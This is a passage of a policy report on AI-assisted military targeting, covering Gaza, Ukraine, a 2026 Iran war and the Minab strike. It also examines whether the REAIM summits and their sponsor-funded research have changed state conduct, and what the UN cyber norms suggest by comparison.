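Israel's military has said publicly that it uses Gospel, a system that recommends targets, in Gaza. Its use of another system, Lavender, is more disputed. In April 2024, +972 Magazine cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a target before approving a strike. The military replied that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources and that analysts examine targets independently.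 Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the system's records.

Ukrainian forces use Delta, a system that combines information from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared map. Both Ukraine and Russia have also used AI to guide some drones. It is uncertain how often these drones attack targets that no human has chosen.

Palantir's Maven software helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the 2026 Iran war, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. These explanations remain allegations, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

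The killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the same war is a weaker example. Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* notes that the strike reportedly relied on detailed intelligence and real-time analysis of his location. That does not establish what AI contributed, or that it chose the target.

None of these uses necessarily broke a REAIM commitment, because the summit documents do not ban AI in targeting. The United States had endorsed the first two documents, including the 2024 passage on human judgement and control over the use of force. It declined to endorse the third, in the same month that the Iran strikes began. To judge whether American forces followed the 2024 passage, outsiders would need information that militaries rarely publish: how long officers spent on each AI suggestion, how often they rejected one, and what they knew about the software's weaknesses.

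The formal presence of a human does very little to ensure real control. Researchers from four European institutions warned the UN in 2025 that human control over decision-support systems is "frequently superficial". The software's speed and complexity can lead people to react to its suggestions when they should question them.

Pearson asks whether international agreements have any effect in practice when the most powerful countries openly ignore them. They could still affect smaller armies, and they may have prevented some bad decisions that never became public. Ministries seldom announce that they have rejected a dangerous system after a legal review. The wars therefore do not prove that the talks have had no effect.

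Any effect these bodies and the REAIM summits have had on major users of military AI has been limited. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, six years before the first REAIM summit. Three years of summits did not prevent large-scale AI-assisted targeting or lead the United States to promptly publish an account of what happened at Minab.

### Do the sponsors' payments compromise the research?

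South Korea and the Netherlands founded REAIM and sponsor the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. They also support some of the expert work behind both the summits and the resolutions, including GC REAIM's. South Korea's foreign ministry funded Unal and Richard's research in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024), which UNODA published three months before the Seoul summit. South Korea and Microsoft supported a 2024 UNIDIR brief with the same title, which the institute prepared for that summit.

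A sceptical delegate could object that two governments pay for research, the researchers recommend more international talks, and the governments then cite that work when they propose the talks. Other countries may think that several independent bodies agree when the same few sponsors and experts are behind all of them. Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, for example, advised GC REAIM and spoke at its UN event alongside the Dutch and South Korean ambassadors, according to HCSS.

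The supporters' best reply is that the experts have published criticism their sponsors might not like. A UNIDIR study funded by South Korea and Spain reported that some participants in the consultations saw REAIM as a Western-led initiative and worried about double standards. It also reported complaints from a few states that they had first seen the 2024 document at the summit.

The researchers also disclose their funding, and UNIDIR has many other donors. The Netherlands and South Korea together provided about 8 per cent of its revenue in 2025, and no public evidence suggests that either government altered a finding. If they stopped paying, the UN's regular budget could not easily replace the money, and small delegations would probably lose some of their training and advice.

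Sponsors influence which questions researchers study. Governments that want armies to use AI responsibly have more reason to fund work on testing or training than to fund a study of how to ban AI from targeting. So even honest research can give diplomats a one-sided set of options.

The problem is most serious for claims about REAIM's success, because participants in the consultations were discussing the summits at meetings that the hosts had convened. Some may have been too polite to say that the summits had changed nothing. Their reports may still be true, but a separate evaluation would be more convincing. Evaluators should include governments that declined to endorse the documents and ask each government which policy it changed.

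### What UN cyber norms suggest

Supporters of voluntary rules can point to the UN's work on cyber security, which began much earlier:

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Russia brings the subject to the General Assembly |
| 2004 | The first group of government experts begins work |
| 2015 | A later expert group agrees on 11 voluntary norms |
| 2019 | The first working group open to all states begins |
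| 2025 | States agree to create a permanent mechanism |

UNIDIR supported the expert groups, according to Digital Watch's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research*. Its road map for military AI uses some of their vocabulary, including "regular institutional dialogue" and voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. The road map is evidently based on the view that military AI could follow a similar path.

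The cyber talks show that voluntary norms can survive years of hostility between major powers and lead to a permanent forum. They are much weaker evidence that norms change conduct. One of the 2015 norms is that states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure in breach of international law. Five months after the experts agreed on it, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. The United States and the United Kingdom later blamed Russian military intelligence. Russia, which had taken part in the expert group, denied responsibility.

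The norms still gave governments a shared standard for criticism. In 2021, the European Union cited them when it condemned cyberattacks from Chinese territory. Such criticism can harm a state diplomatically, though not always enough to stop the next attack.

Military AI differs from cyber security in two ways. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the cyber norms in 2015, whereas the United States now rejects a UN role in governing military AI and Russia disputes the idea of "responsible" use. Evidence is also harder to obtain. Victims of a cyberattack can examine the malicious software on their own computers, but survivors of an air strike have no access to the program that suggested the target, because it stays with the armed forces that attacked them.

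The cyber talks produced one tool that would help to show whether these bodies influence states. UNIDIR hosts a voluntary survey in which governments describe how they have put the UN's cyber norms into practice. Participants in the 2025 consultations asked for a UN-led system to measure countries' readiness and progress on military AI. If governments used that system to name each policy, review procedure or training course they had changed, and to say what prompted the change, researchers could begin to count the effects. Governments might exaggerate, but researchers could check a named document much more easily than an anonymous remark at a consultation.
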